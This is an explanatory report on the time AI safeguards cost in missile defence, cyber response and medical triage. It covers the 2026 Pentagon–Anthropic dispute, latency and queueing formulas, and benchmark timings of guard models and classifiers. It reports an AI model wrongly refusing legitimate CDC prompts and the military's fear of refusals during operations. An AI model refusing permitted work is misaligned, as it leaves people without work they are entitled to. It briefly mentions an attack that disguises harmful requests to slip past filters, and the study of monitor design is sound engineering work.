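# How Much Time AI Safeguards Take in Air Defence, Cyber Response and Medical Triage

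## The argument that safeguards are too slow

An AI safeguard is any check that can stop, change or delay what an AI system says or does. Some safeguards are small programs that scan each question before the system answers it, and others are rules that require a person to approve an action before it happens. Most take some time, and people who want fewer restrictions on AI in emergencies often argue that there is no time to spare. Missile defence crews, security teams with an intruder in their network and nurses sorting patients in a crowded emergency department do all have limited time. Whether a particular safeguard is too slow for them depends on how long it takes and how long they have, both of which can be measured.

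In 2026 the argument reached the newspapers and then two federal courts through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

### The missile question

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on how the military could use the model and to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

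Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, tested the weapons restriction against hypothetical cases. In one, a swarm of drones descends on a base where everyone is asleep. In another, which he described to the news site Pirate Wires (2026), a barrage of missiles approaches at hypersonic speed, the military has 90 seconds to act, and there is a safe way to destroy them that a human could not carry out. He said Anthropic's side conceded that this might be an exception but added, "just call me every time something happens and you need an exception."

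Other accounts of the exchange differ in detail. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) was the first report, and it placed the exchange in early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered that the Pentagon should check with the company in the middle of the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January, and quotes a defence official summarising Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Michael later swore that the exchange took place on 4 December. In his version, officials would have to "call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines.

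An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that the accusation was "patently false", and that every version of the contract language the company had proposed "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses". Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

People who were not in the room cannot settle this, but Michael's own retellings do not all include the phone call. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him on the podcast *All-In* recalling the company's reply as "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." An exception written into the contract in advance adds no delay on the day, while a phone call could use up the whole 90 seconds before anyone picked up. Both accounts may be partly true, if the draft permitted missile defence and Anthropic wanted a call about anything nobody had thought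 to list. This is a guess, though it would fit Michael's broader complaint that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people.

The talks failed, and in late February and early March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company sued over both designations. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse wrote on 20 November that the court was likely to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

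### Contract terms and runtime checks

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about which uses of Claude were permitted. Even the judges who sided with the Pentagon described it that way. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department acted after Anthropic refused to relax "contractual prohibitions" on the use of Claude.

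A contract term binds the people who use a model but does not affect how the model runs. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, and that the company could not directly see how the military used the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that once the military deploys Claude, the company cannot access or operate any of the filters or monitors that run alongside it. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security agencies, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interfere with the model.

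If the missiles had come while the contract forbade this use, neither the contract nor any software would have slowed Claude. An officer could have gone ahead and risked a legal dispute afterwards, or lost time waiting for Anthropic to call back because of the promise the department had made.

A runtime check, by contrast, acts while the system is handling a request, and it can delay or block the result whatever the people involved would prefer. Michael also worried about these checks. After the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, he learned that Anthropic had asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in it. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as beginning to wonder what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. Katsas gave weight to the same fear. In a passage that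 Defense News quoted, he wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and of important military operations failing as a result.

The concern has some basis. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Claude Gov has different guardrails, but Anthropic also trains caution into its models, and that training remains in place on a classified network. However, the department and its contractors test each new model before anyone relies on it, and they can look for such refusals then. The District Court also treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment, so the company could not add a guardrail during an operation. The remaining risk is that a model refuses a legitimate request. This is primarily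 an accuracy problem, but it also causes delay because someone then has to find another way to do the task.

Contract terms cause a separate problem, which arises earlier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses of it. The worry is reasonable, because planners who do not know whether they may use a tool will hesitate to build a defence around it. Michael says he spent three months negotiating, but those months pass before any missile is in the air, and a faster filter would not shorten them.

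### Where safeguards cost time

The word "safeguards" covers more than a supplier's terms, and the delays that safeguards can cause have little in common.

Input and output filters are separate programs, usually classifiers, that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or disallowed. A filter adds its running time to the response only if the answer has to wait for it. Checks against written rules use a document of principles, which some developers call a constitution. The developer may train the model on this document beforehand, which adds no step when a request arrives. The model may also compare a draft answer with the document before releasing it, which makes the user wait for the comparison.

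A refusal is quick, but the user then loses time rewording the request, switching to another tool or phoning someone authorised to change the settings.

With human confirmation, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, so it can act only as fast as that person can read, think and press a button, and it takes longer if they are away from their post. The Pentagon insists on such a step in one field, nuclear weapons. A senior defence official told reporters that a human stays in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ" them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

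In Michael's story, the delay comes from getting a supplier's permission. This kind of delay is the hardest to predict, because it depends on who answers the phone and what they need to know before they agree. Nobody would design a missile defence that relied on calling a software company during an attack, but that is not evidence of how long a filter or a trained operator takes.

### Terms for measuring delay

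Latency is the time a user waits between making a request and getting the result. Compute overhead is the extra computation a safeguard needs, as a percentage of the model's own. If a filter does one unit of computation for every hundred the model does, the overhead is 1 per cent.

A safeguard's computing overhead is not a reliable guide to the delay it causes. Users may notice no delay from a filter with a large overhead if it runs on its own hardware while the model is busy. Even a trivial program can hold everything up for a second if it runs at the far end of a slow network connection.

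A safeguard delays a response only if it lengthens the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the total time. Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to take a patient's blood pressure, a computer meanwhile spends ten seconds checking the patient's drug list, and treatment needs both results. Doubling the computer's time would not delay treatment, because the drug check would still finish before the blood pressure reading, which is on the critical path.

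The decision window runs from the first usable warning to the last moment at which acting still helps. In Michael's story it is 90 seconds; real windows depend on how the missile flies and where the sensors are. Slack is the time left in the window after every step other than the safeguard. As an invented example, if confirming the track, telling a warhead from a decoy and choosing a weapon take 75 of the 90 seconds, the slack is 15 seconds. A half-second filter fits easily in that time, but a two-minute telephone call is longer than the whole window.

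### The argument in four premises

With these terms the speed argument can take its strongest form. For a given safeguard and a given task, it runs:

1. The safeguard lies on the critical path.
2. Its delay exceeds the slack.
3. The harm from the delay exceeds the harm from the errors that the safeguard would catch.
4. No faster arrangement gives the same protection.

If all four conditions hold, the safeguard should be removed, at least for that task. If any one fails, the conclusion does not follow. The argument can apply even to a safeguard that is usually quick, because an occasional delay can cause failure in the one case that matters.

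Each premise can be tested by measurement or comparison. Engineers can list the steps in order and identify which ones must wait for others. They can time the safeguard, including its slowest cases, and compare the result with the slack. Harm is harder to quantify, but it is clear enough what to compare: how often the system errs with and without the check, how much harm those errors do, and how much harm delay does. Anyone who proposes a faster arrangement can test it in the same way as the one it would replace.

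Michael's remarks can be used to support several of the premises. Few would dispute his point about slack. Speaking to Pirate Wires about Golden Dome, the proposed US missile shield that would sit partly in space, he said it was impractical to station people there to see, target and shoot a missile within 90 seconds. This counts against having a person confirm each shot, but not against filters or against a contract that already allows the shot.

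He also argued on *All-In* that automated interception in space carries little risk, because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". Anthropic defended its restriction by saying that Claude is not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill American service members or civilians. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a mistake by an interceptor in orbit would have very different consequences from a mistake by an armed drone over a town. The department seems to accept that the risks differ. Michael said that it was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk, SecurityWeek reported, and its nuclear policy keeps a human decision in place even though a nuclear attack might leave very little time.

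The last premise is the weakest part of the missile story as an argument against safeguards, because a faster arrangement was available. This was pre-authorisation, which means approving a defined class of actions in advance under defined conditions. Anthropic says that all its drafts contained such an approval for missile defence. Michael objected that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. This is a fair objection to running a whole department on a list of exceptions, since an emergency that nobody had listed could leave an officer waiting for a call. The objection is much weaker for incoming missiles, which both sides had discussed in advance.

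The "all lawful uses" clause that Michael wanted instead also approves uses in advance, and it is the broadest such approval on offer. During an attack, it would be exactly as fast as a missile-defence exception. The two clauses differ in what they protect against. Michael said the law and the military's existing policies and safety tests were enough restriction, while Amodei held that the law had not caught up with some of what AI makes possible.

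## How to calculate and measure the delay

The first two premises of the speed argument are that the safeguard lies on the critical path and that its delay exceeds the slack. Testing them requires a figure for the delay, which depends on more than the safeguard's running time. A half-second filter can delay a user by half a second, several minutes or not at all, depending on what runs in parallel with it, how often it runs and what happens after it blocks something.

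### Checks in series and in parallel

When checks run one after another, their delays add up. If an input filter delays the model by 40 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) and an output filter then delays the answer by another 60 ms, the answer arrives 100 ms later than it would without the filters.

A check that runs beside other steps costs only the time by which it outlasts the slowest of them:

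added delay = check time − time of the slowest other branch (or zero, if the result is negative)

Suppose a model takes 2 seconds to draft an answer, and an input filter starts at the same time. A filter that takes 300 ms adds no delay, but one that takes 2.5 seconds holds back the finished draft for half a second.

The formula applies to each request separately, and averages can hide delays. For example, a check might run in parallel with a branch that always takes 3 seconds. If the check takes 1 second for nine requests in ten and 11 seconds for the tenth, its average is 2 seconds, which suggests that it adds no delay. In fact, it delays one request in ten by 8 seconds.

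Some checks have to run in series. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Uber puts around its customer-facing AI agents. One filter must clear each request before the agent starts work, and another must clear each reply before the customer sees it, so both are on the critical path. Starting the agent before the first filter finishes would save time, but the agent might then take an action, such as sending a payment, before the filter could block it.

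### Agents multiply the delay

An agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and using each result to choose its next call. The calls therefore run mostly in series, and so does any check that must clear each one:

added delay per task = number of calls × delay per check

A check of 50 ms is imperceptible in a single answer. Over 200 calls it costs 10 seconds.

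*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that long tasks often involve dozens or hundreds of serial calls. It uses a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a prompt or an answer is allowed. The guard model follows the agent's work but can block only the final reply, which avoids a wait at every call. A harmful tool call can therefore take effect before the guard model gives a verdict.

Repeated checks add little delay to short tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) timed a guard model on a standard set of test tasks for agents. Each check took 0.6 seconds and tasks averaged 4.22 checks, so checking took 2.53 seconds per task, or about 7 per cent of the total time. At the same rate, checking 200 calls in one task would take two minutes, which is longer than the 90 seconds in Michael's missile story.

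Blocking adds further delay if the agent has to revise its plan. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation (2026)* tested a guard that sends a rejected plan back to the agent with feedback. The average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the largest added delay was 24 seconds. Delays that long usually occurred when the agent had a long context to read and had used up its permitted attempts.

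A fast check can also leave work for a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared a guard that took 1.57 seconds per step and gave its reasons with one that took 0.15 seconds and returned only "safe" or "unsafe". An operator who receives a case from the faster guard has to re-examine the full record. Timing only the machines would therefore favour the faster guard, even if it added several minutes to the operator's review.

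### Slow calls in long runs

Most systems are sometimes much slower than usual. Engineers call the delay in the slowest cases "tail latency" and describe it with percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median time, 95 in 100 within the p95, and 99 in 100 within the p99.

A user who makes one request seldom meets the slowest 1 in 100, but an agent that makes many will probably meet it. If each call has probability *q* of being slow, and the calls are independent, then:

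chance that a run of *n* calls meets at least one slow call = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one slow call is 63 per cent over 100 calls and 87 per cent over 200. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over 200 calls, slow calls would have to be rarer than about 1 in 20,000.

Real calls are often not independent, because one overloaded server can slow many of them at once. Slow calls then bunch together, so fewer runs include any, but those that do tend to include several. The average delay stays the same, but the slowest runs take longer.

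Percentiles, unlike averages, cannot simply be added together. Suppose a task calls a check 100 times, and the check takes 50 ms in 99 cases out of 100 and 2 seconds in the other. An engineer who allowed 2 seconds for every call would expect the checks to add 200 seconds to a bad run. If the calls are independent, however, more than 99 runs in 100 contain at most four slow calls, so the checks add less than 13 seconds. The only safe way to find the p99 of a whole task is to time whole tasks.

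### Waiting for a shared approver

When several agents or operators share one approver, a request may have to wait before the approver even looks at it. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average total time, from the arrival of a request to the decision:

mean total time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of decisions the approver can make per minute when requests are waiting. An approver who needs 30 seconds per decision has a service rate of two a minute. If one request arrives each minute, the mean total time is 1 / (2 − 1), or 1 minute. If 1.8 arrive each minute, it is 1 / (2 − 1.8), or 5 minutes. The approver still spends 30 seconds on each decision, so a request waits in the queue for four and a half minutes on average.

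| Requests per minute | Share of time the approver is busy | Mean total time | Share of requests that take over 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute | 22% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 47% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 74% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes | 86% |

The last column comes from the same model, in which the chance of waiting longer than *t* minutes is e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × *t*). A queue forms even though the approver has time to spare, because requests arrive unevenly and the approver can't use idle minutes to decide requests that haven't arrived yet. At two or more requests a minute, the queue grows without limit.

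The formula assumes that one person handles requests in order of arrival, that requests come at random at a steady average rate, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that decision times follow an exponential distribution, in which most decisions are quick and a few take much longer than average. It applies only after the queue has had time to settle.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that drops the assumption about decision times:

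mean wait before service = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean decision time

Here ρ is the share of time the approver is busy, and c is the standard deviation of the decision times divided by their mean. Exponentially distributed decision times have a c of 1, which gives the example's wait of four and a half minutes. If every decision took exactly 30 seconds, c would be 0 and the wait would halve to two and a quarter minutes. If c were 2, because a few cases needed long investigation, the wait would exceed 11 minutes. A few difficult cases can therefore delay everyone behind them, even if the average decision time stays the same.

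In their model, when a queue builds up, each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so a reviewer who weighs these delays will let more low-risk cases through unchecked and examine the rest less thoroughly. Some of the missed errors come back later as extra work. This result comes from mathematics rather than observation of real reviewers, but it is a reason to measure how many errors an approver catches under load as well as how long people wait.

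The assumption of steady arrivals is weakest in emergencies. If ten alarms reach one approver together and each takes exactly 30 seconds, the tenth decision comes after 5 minutes, even if the rest of the day was quiet. Adding a second approver to the queue of 1.8 requests a minute would cut the mean total time from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two other responses to an overloaded reviewer: slowing the system down or pausing its low-priority agents.

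Some requests will still run out of time. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, allows the system to defer such a request, reject it or pass it to someone else, but never to treat the expired deadline as approval. It also requires a fresh check after a wait, because the evidence supporting the request may be out of date.

### The cost of a wrongful block

A wrongful block is a safeguard's refusal of a legitimate request. Its expected cost in time is:

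expected delay = probability of a wrongful block × recovery time

Recovery time runs from the refusal until the user has what they needed, including the time it takes to notice the refusal. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 legitimate request in 200 and recovery takes 4 minutes, the expected delay is 1.2 seconds per legitimate request.

For a system that sends some requests to a person, the average added delay is the sum of three parts:

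average added delay = check time on the critical path + (share sent to a person × total time with that person) + (probability of a wrongful block × recovery time)

If the same filter adds 50 ms and sends 2 per cent of requests to an approver who takes a minute in all, the average delay is 2.45 seconds: 0.05 for running the filter, 1.2 for wrongful blocks and 1.2 for approvals. In this invented example, the filter's running time accounts for only 2 per cent of the delay it causes. Making it twice as fast would hardly matter, while halving its wrongful blocks would save an average of 0.6 seconds per request.

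In an emergency, the average also doesn't show how unevenly the delay is spread across users. If one user in 200 loses 4 minutes to a wrongful block and the other 199 lose nothing, the average loss from wrongful blocks is only 1.2 seconds. But if the blocked user had 90 seconds to act, they can't complete the task in time.

### Hard deadlines and gradual losses

*Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases* (Stankovic, Son and Hansson, 1999) distinguishes real-time computing from fast computing. Fast computing aims for a low average response time, while a real-time system has to meet the time limit of each job.

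Suppose the slack is 15 seconds, as in the earlier missile example, and two checks are available. One always takes 10 seconds. The other takes 1 second in 98 cases out of 100 and 60 seconds in the other two, for an average of 2.2 seconds. The second check is more than four times as fast on average, but it misses the deadline in 2 per cent of cases, while the first never does. For a hard deadline, the figure to compare is the probability that the delay exceeds the slack. The slack also varies, because some attacks give more warning than others, so this probability has to account for variation in both the delay and the slack.

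Many emergencies have no single deadline. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, a study of trauma care that dates from the 1990s, separate three patterns:

- Under urgency, the loss grows with every moment of delay.
- With a deadline, delay costs little or nothing until a certain point and a great deal after it.
- With an uncertain deadline, the point exists but nobody knows exactly when it will come.

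When the deadline is uncertain, every second of delay can raise the chance of acting too late. If an intruder is equally likely to start deleting files at any moment in the next ten minutes, there is a 5 per cent chance that the deletion will start before a 30-second check ends.

Horvitz and Seiver measure the damage from a delay by the expected cost of delayed action, which is the expected value of the best action available now minus the expected value of the best action available after the delay. Both values are averages over everything that might be wrong, so a less likely possibility can affect them more than the most likely one. In one of their cases, an unconscious motorcyclist most probably has a severe permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference. There is also a 10 per cent chance of bleeding inside the skull, and that possibility makes it urgent to get the patient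 to a trauma centre.

If the loss grows by the same amount each minute, the average delay is enough to calculate the expected harm. If the loss accelerates or there is a deadline, using the average gives too little weight to the slowest cases.

### The break-even rule

The third premise of the speed argument compares the harm from delay with the harm from errors that the safeguard would catch. The comparison needs four quantities:

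- *e* is the probability that the system's proposed action is wrong.
- *c* is the share of wrong actions that the check catches.
- *H* is the harm avoided each time it catches one.
- *L* is the expected harm from waiting, averaged over all requests.

Without the check, the expected harm per request is *e* × *H*. With it, the errors that slip through cause *e* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, and waiting adds *L*. The check reduces total harm when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

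*e* × *c* × *H* > *L*

A check is worth its delay when the probability of an error, times the share of errors the check catches, times the harm avoided by catching one, exceeds the harm from waiting, *L*. If losses grow steadily, *L* is the harm per minute times the average added delay in minutes, including time lost to wrongful blocks. If there is a hard deadline, *L* is the increase in the probability of missing the deadline times the harm of missing it.

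Suppose the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the check catches 80 per cent of its errors, and each caught error avoids 100 units of harm. The check then avoids an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 100, or 1.6 units of harm per request. If each minute of waiting causes half a unit of harm, the check is worth having as long as it adds less than 3.2 minutes on average. If there is a deadline instead, and missing it causes 200 units of harm, the check may raise the chance of a miss by no more than 0.8 percentage points. The steady 10-second check in the previous example stays within that limit, but the one with the lower average delay does not.

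*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first presented in 1991) applied the same reasoning to a computer's own analysis. Protos, an experimental program that gave advice on medical emergencies, kept analysing a case only while the expected benefit of more analysis exceeded the harm from delay. In a simplified example with a possible life-threatening breathing problem, it stopped after 20 seconds. When Horvitz and Rutledge set the harm from delay lower and changed nothing else, it continued for 40 seconds.

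Protos measured harm on a common scale based on a doctor's judgements. The doctor, Rutledge himself, estimated what risk of instant, painless death would be as bad as receiving treatment at a given time, then did the same for later times. The difference between two estimates gave the harm from the delay in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. These estimates are one expert's opinion, and another doctor might have given different ones.

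The uncertainty is usually greater for AI errors, which may be rare and of a new type. The rule can still be used in reverse, by dividing *L* by *c* × *H* to find the lowest error rate at which the check is worthwhile. In the example above, a check that adds one minute causes a loss of half a unit, so the system would have to be wrong in more than 0.6 per cent of cases to justify the check. People who disagree about the safeguard can then argue about whether the true error rate is above or below that figure, and run tests to find out.

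The harm avoided depends on how much time remains after the catch, because stopping a wrong action avoids less harm when it is too late to take the right one. The share of errors caught may also fall as the approver's queue grows, so a rate measured during a quiet period could overstate the check's benefit. Passing the test shows only that the check is better than no check, and a faster arrangement might give the same protection.

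### A measurement protocol

To measure the delay, the system should record when each request arrives, when each check starts and finishes, when the model starts, when its first output appears, and when the answer or action is complete. If a person is involved, it should also record when the case joins the queue, when the approver opens it and when they decide. The clocks on different machines must agree. Engineers can use these records to separate waiting time from working time and see which steps were on the critical path.

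For human approvers, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends measuring how long cases have been in the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, and how often approvers escalate a case or override the system. It recommends planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the approvers catch. This gives the catch rate needed for the break-even rule, measured under the same workload as the waiting times.

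The next step is to run the same requests with the check on and off. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 380 matched pairs, running both halves of each pair on the same graphics processor and discarding warm-up runs. Their guard examines each token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. They let the guard reach its verdicts but not stop the answer, so both runs produced identical text and the difference in time came from the guard alone.

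They also reported time to first token, the wait before any output appears, separately from total time. For a long answer, the added delay was 24 ms for the first token and 2.4 seconds for the last. A reader following the text as it appears would notice little, while a program that needs the complete answer would wait an extra 2.4 seconds.

This type of test leaves out the delay from wrongful blocks and retries, because the guard never stops an answer. To measure that delay, engineers need a second set of runs with blocking switched on, timed until the user recovers from the block. Wei and colleagues also handled one request at a time and excluded network time, so their figures show only the delay the guard adds on an otherwise idle machine.

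Checks can take longer under realistic load. When Pal and colleagues raised the traffic on one processor from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median time for a check rose only from 19 to 25 ms, but p99 rose from 77 to 104 ms. *ZeroGate* recommends that capacity tests also vary how bursty the arrivals are, how long reviews take and how many requests people cancel. For emergency use, the test should include the worst burst that planners expect.

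Engineers should then report the median, p95 and p99 separately, because they can move in different directions from the average. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed a small memory filter over 10,000 runs per condition. When the filter had to remove something, its average time fell slightly, from 241 to 237 microseconds (millionths of a second), but its p99 rose from 352 to 402. The average alone would have suggested that removal slightly reduced the delay. The times are tiny, and the test used a mock model in isolation.

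Requests that never finish belong in the results too. At Uber, the system rejected 2.1 per cent of prompts before the filter ran because they were too long for it. A log of completed checks would omit these prompts, even though some of the users may have had to start again. It would also omit timeouts, which count as missed deadlines.

Finally, the number of runs has to suit the risk. With 100 runs, p99 depends on one or two observations, whereas 10,000 runs provide about 100 slower cases to examine. Estimating the share of runs that exceed the slack takes as much data. A check with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would still miss no deadlines in 300 independent runs about one time in 20.

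## Input and output classifiers

In published measurements, an input or output classifier takes from a few milliseconds to more than four seconds to return a single verdict. Most of this variation comes from how much text the classifier processes and how much it generates before giving that verdict.

### The path of one request

When a doctor types a question into a hospital's AI assistant, the question travels over the network to a server and waits there if the server is busy. The input filter then checks the question. If the filter allows it, the model reads the question and writes an answer one token at a time. The output filter checks the answer, either as the model writes it or once it is complete, and the server sends the approved text back to the doctor.

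A request may have to wait in a queue at either filter, and a filter that runs on another company's servers adds a second trip over the network. Pal and colleagues tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic as filters for Uber's agents. Network and serving time kept these models from reliably answering within 100 ms, so Uber runs its filter on its own servers.

The output filter can cause the longest wait, because it can't judge a complete answer until the model has finished writing.

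### Small classifiers on text embeddings

The lightest filters use two small programs. The first, an embedding model, turns the prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The second, a simple statistical classifier, is trained to identify lists that tend to come from harmful prompts.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) paired an embedding model of 33 million parameters with each of seven classifiers. On a Tesla T4, an older data-centre processor, the embedding took 35 ms and the fastest classifier 2.3 ms, for a total of 37.6 ms. The abstract gives this as the end-to-end time, but it covers only the embedding and the classifier.

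The whole pipeline, including data conversion and waits for the processor, took an average of 55 ms with the same classifier, and the averages for all seven ranged from 53 to 194 ms. The p99 times ranged from 285 to 541 ms, but each is based on only 100 prompts, too few for a reliable figure. The test also ran one prompt at a time on a single machine, so the results leave out network time and queues.

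Ahmed and colleagues compare their filter with Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2, for which they give a time of 255 ms. They took that figure from earlier work and did not time the model on their own hardware, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much time the small filter saves.

The most accurate of the seven classifiers caught 95.9 per cent of harmful prompts in the main test. At the same setting, it missed all 60 prompts from an attack called DrAttack, which hides a harmful request inside something innocent, such as a research question. An embedding of the whole prompt can easily obscure a disguised request surrounded by harmless text. A more sensitive setting caught all 60, but the operator would have to know about the attack to choose it.

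### Guard models that answer in one token

A guard model can follow the meaning of a prompt more closely, because it is a language model itself. It receives a set of rules together with the text to judge, and it writes its verdict. Norgren (2026), in *Attention Once Is All You Need*, gives the usual formula for how long a language model takes:

response time = time to read the prompt + (number of output tokens × time per output token)

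The model can read all the tokens of a prompt together, because they are all there from the start. It has to write its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For a chat answer of several hundred tokens, writing usually takes most of the time. A guard model that writes only "allow" or "block" produces a single token, so it spends nearly all its time reading.

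The guard also processes its instructions and policy along with the user's message on every request. At Uber, this fixed text makes up about 93 per cent of the tokens the guard receives.

Prefix caching lets the guard skip fixed text that has already been processed. A language model computes intermediate values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. The server can store the values for the fixed text and reuse them whenever a new request begins with exactly the same tokens. In a 1,000-token request with Uber's proportions, the guard would have to process only 70 new tokens. The time falls by a smaller factor than the number of tokens processed, because the model must still relate the new tokens to the stored ones and every call has some fixed overhead.

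The cache helps only up to the first token that differs, so the order of the text matters. Norgren points out that ordinary prefix caching saves almost nothing when live data changes the prompt with every update. If an emergency system put a radar feed or a patient's latest readings ahead of the policy, the guard would have to reprocess the policy each time the data changed. Putting the policy first avoids this with no drawback. Norgren goes further by having the model process new data as it arrives, before anyone asks a question.

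Uber's guard model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, so it runs faster than its size suggests. In the load test that gave median times of 19 to 25 ms, Pal and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile time rose only from 57 to 61 ms. These figures are for one processor and a maximum of 4,096 tokens per request, and they exclude time spent in the network and the surrounding application. The filter checks each customer exchange twice, which typically takes 40 to 50 ms in total.

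A smaller guard model would not necessarily save time overall, because it may wrongly block more legitimate requests. In an earlier comparison, a model with 3 billion parameters took a median of 81 ms per check, against 95 ms for the one Uber chose. But it approved only 49 to 67 per cent of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99 per cent.

The chosen model took 95 ms in that comparison, about four times its later median. Uber had changed its serving system in the meantime, and the later figure covers only the model call.

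### Guard models that reason first

Some guard models write an explanation before they give a verdict, which makes them more accurate but much slower. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, compared two 8-billion-parameter guard models on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor. Llama Guard 3, which gives only a short verdict, took 111 ms per query. GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning first, took 4.4 seconds.

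GuardReasoner also performed better, scoring 83.8 on F1 against 75.6 for Llama Guard 3. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. GuardReasoner wrote about 289 tokens per query, at roughly 15 ms each, which took nearly all of the 4.4 seconds.

Much of this writing is unnecessary. Sai and colleagues trained a guard called CoLaGuard on written explanations, then replaced them stage by stage with "latent" steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back to itself as the next input instead of turning it into a word. With six latent steps, CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's score and was 12.9 times faster, taking 342 ms. When the researchers removed the steps, the score fell to 80.9.

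Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, used a similar method but let the guard stop as soon as it was ready to decide. They compared it with GuardReasoner at three sizes:

| Parameters | GuardReasoner | RealGuard | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 425 ms | 27 ms | 15.7 times |
| 3 billion | 622 ms | 49 ms | 12.6 times |
| 8 billion | 792 ms | 57 ms | 13.9 times |

RealGuard's average F1 score was about 1 to 2 points higher than GuardReasoner's at each size.

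The test in *SAFETY SENTRY* showed that a fast guard that returns only a label can leave the person handling the case to work out the reasons. RealGuard has a separate component that writes an explanation on request in about a quarter of a second, without delaying the verdict. The explanations need some caution because they may not describe what led to the verdict, and in one example the component wrote a fluent defence of a wrong decision.

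The two research groups tested some of the same models and got very different times. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides a third set of measurements, including times for Llama Guard 3 on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card.

| Measured by | Processor | Llama Guard 3 | CoLaGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Not named | 29 ms | 59 ms | 792 ms |
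| Llorente-Saguer | RTX 3090 | 74 ms | – | – |
| Sai and colleagues | H100 | 111 ms | 342 ms | 4,408 ms |

All three guards in the table have 8 billion parameters. The H100 is the faster of the two named processors, yet Llama Guard 3 took longer on it, so the software or the test prompts must have made a large difference.

Batching may explain some of the rest. Liu and colleagues processed eight inputs at once and reported the time per input. If they divided the time for the whole batch by eight, their figure is a fair measure of server throughput, but each request waited up to eight times as long as the reported time.

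GuardReasoner took about 13 times as long as CoLaGuard in both tests, although the times themselves differed much more between the tests. An engineer can therefore use published results to choose between designs, but has to time the chosen guard on the hardware that will run it.

### Probes and streaming monitors

A separate guard model reads the same text as the model it guards. A probe, which is a very small classifier, avoids this duplication by judging the text from the guarded model's activations, the internal values that model computes as it reads.

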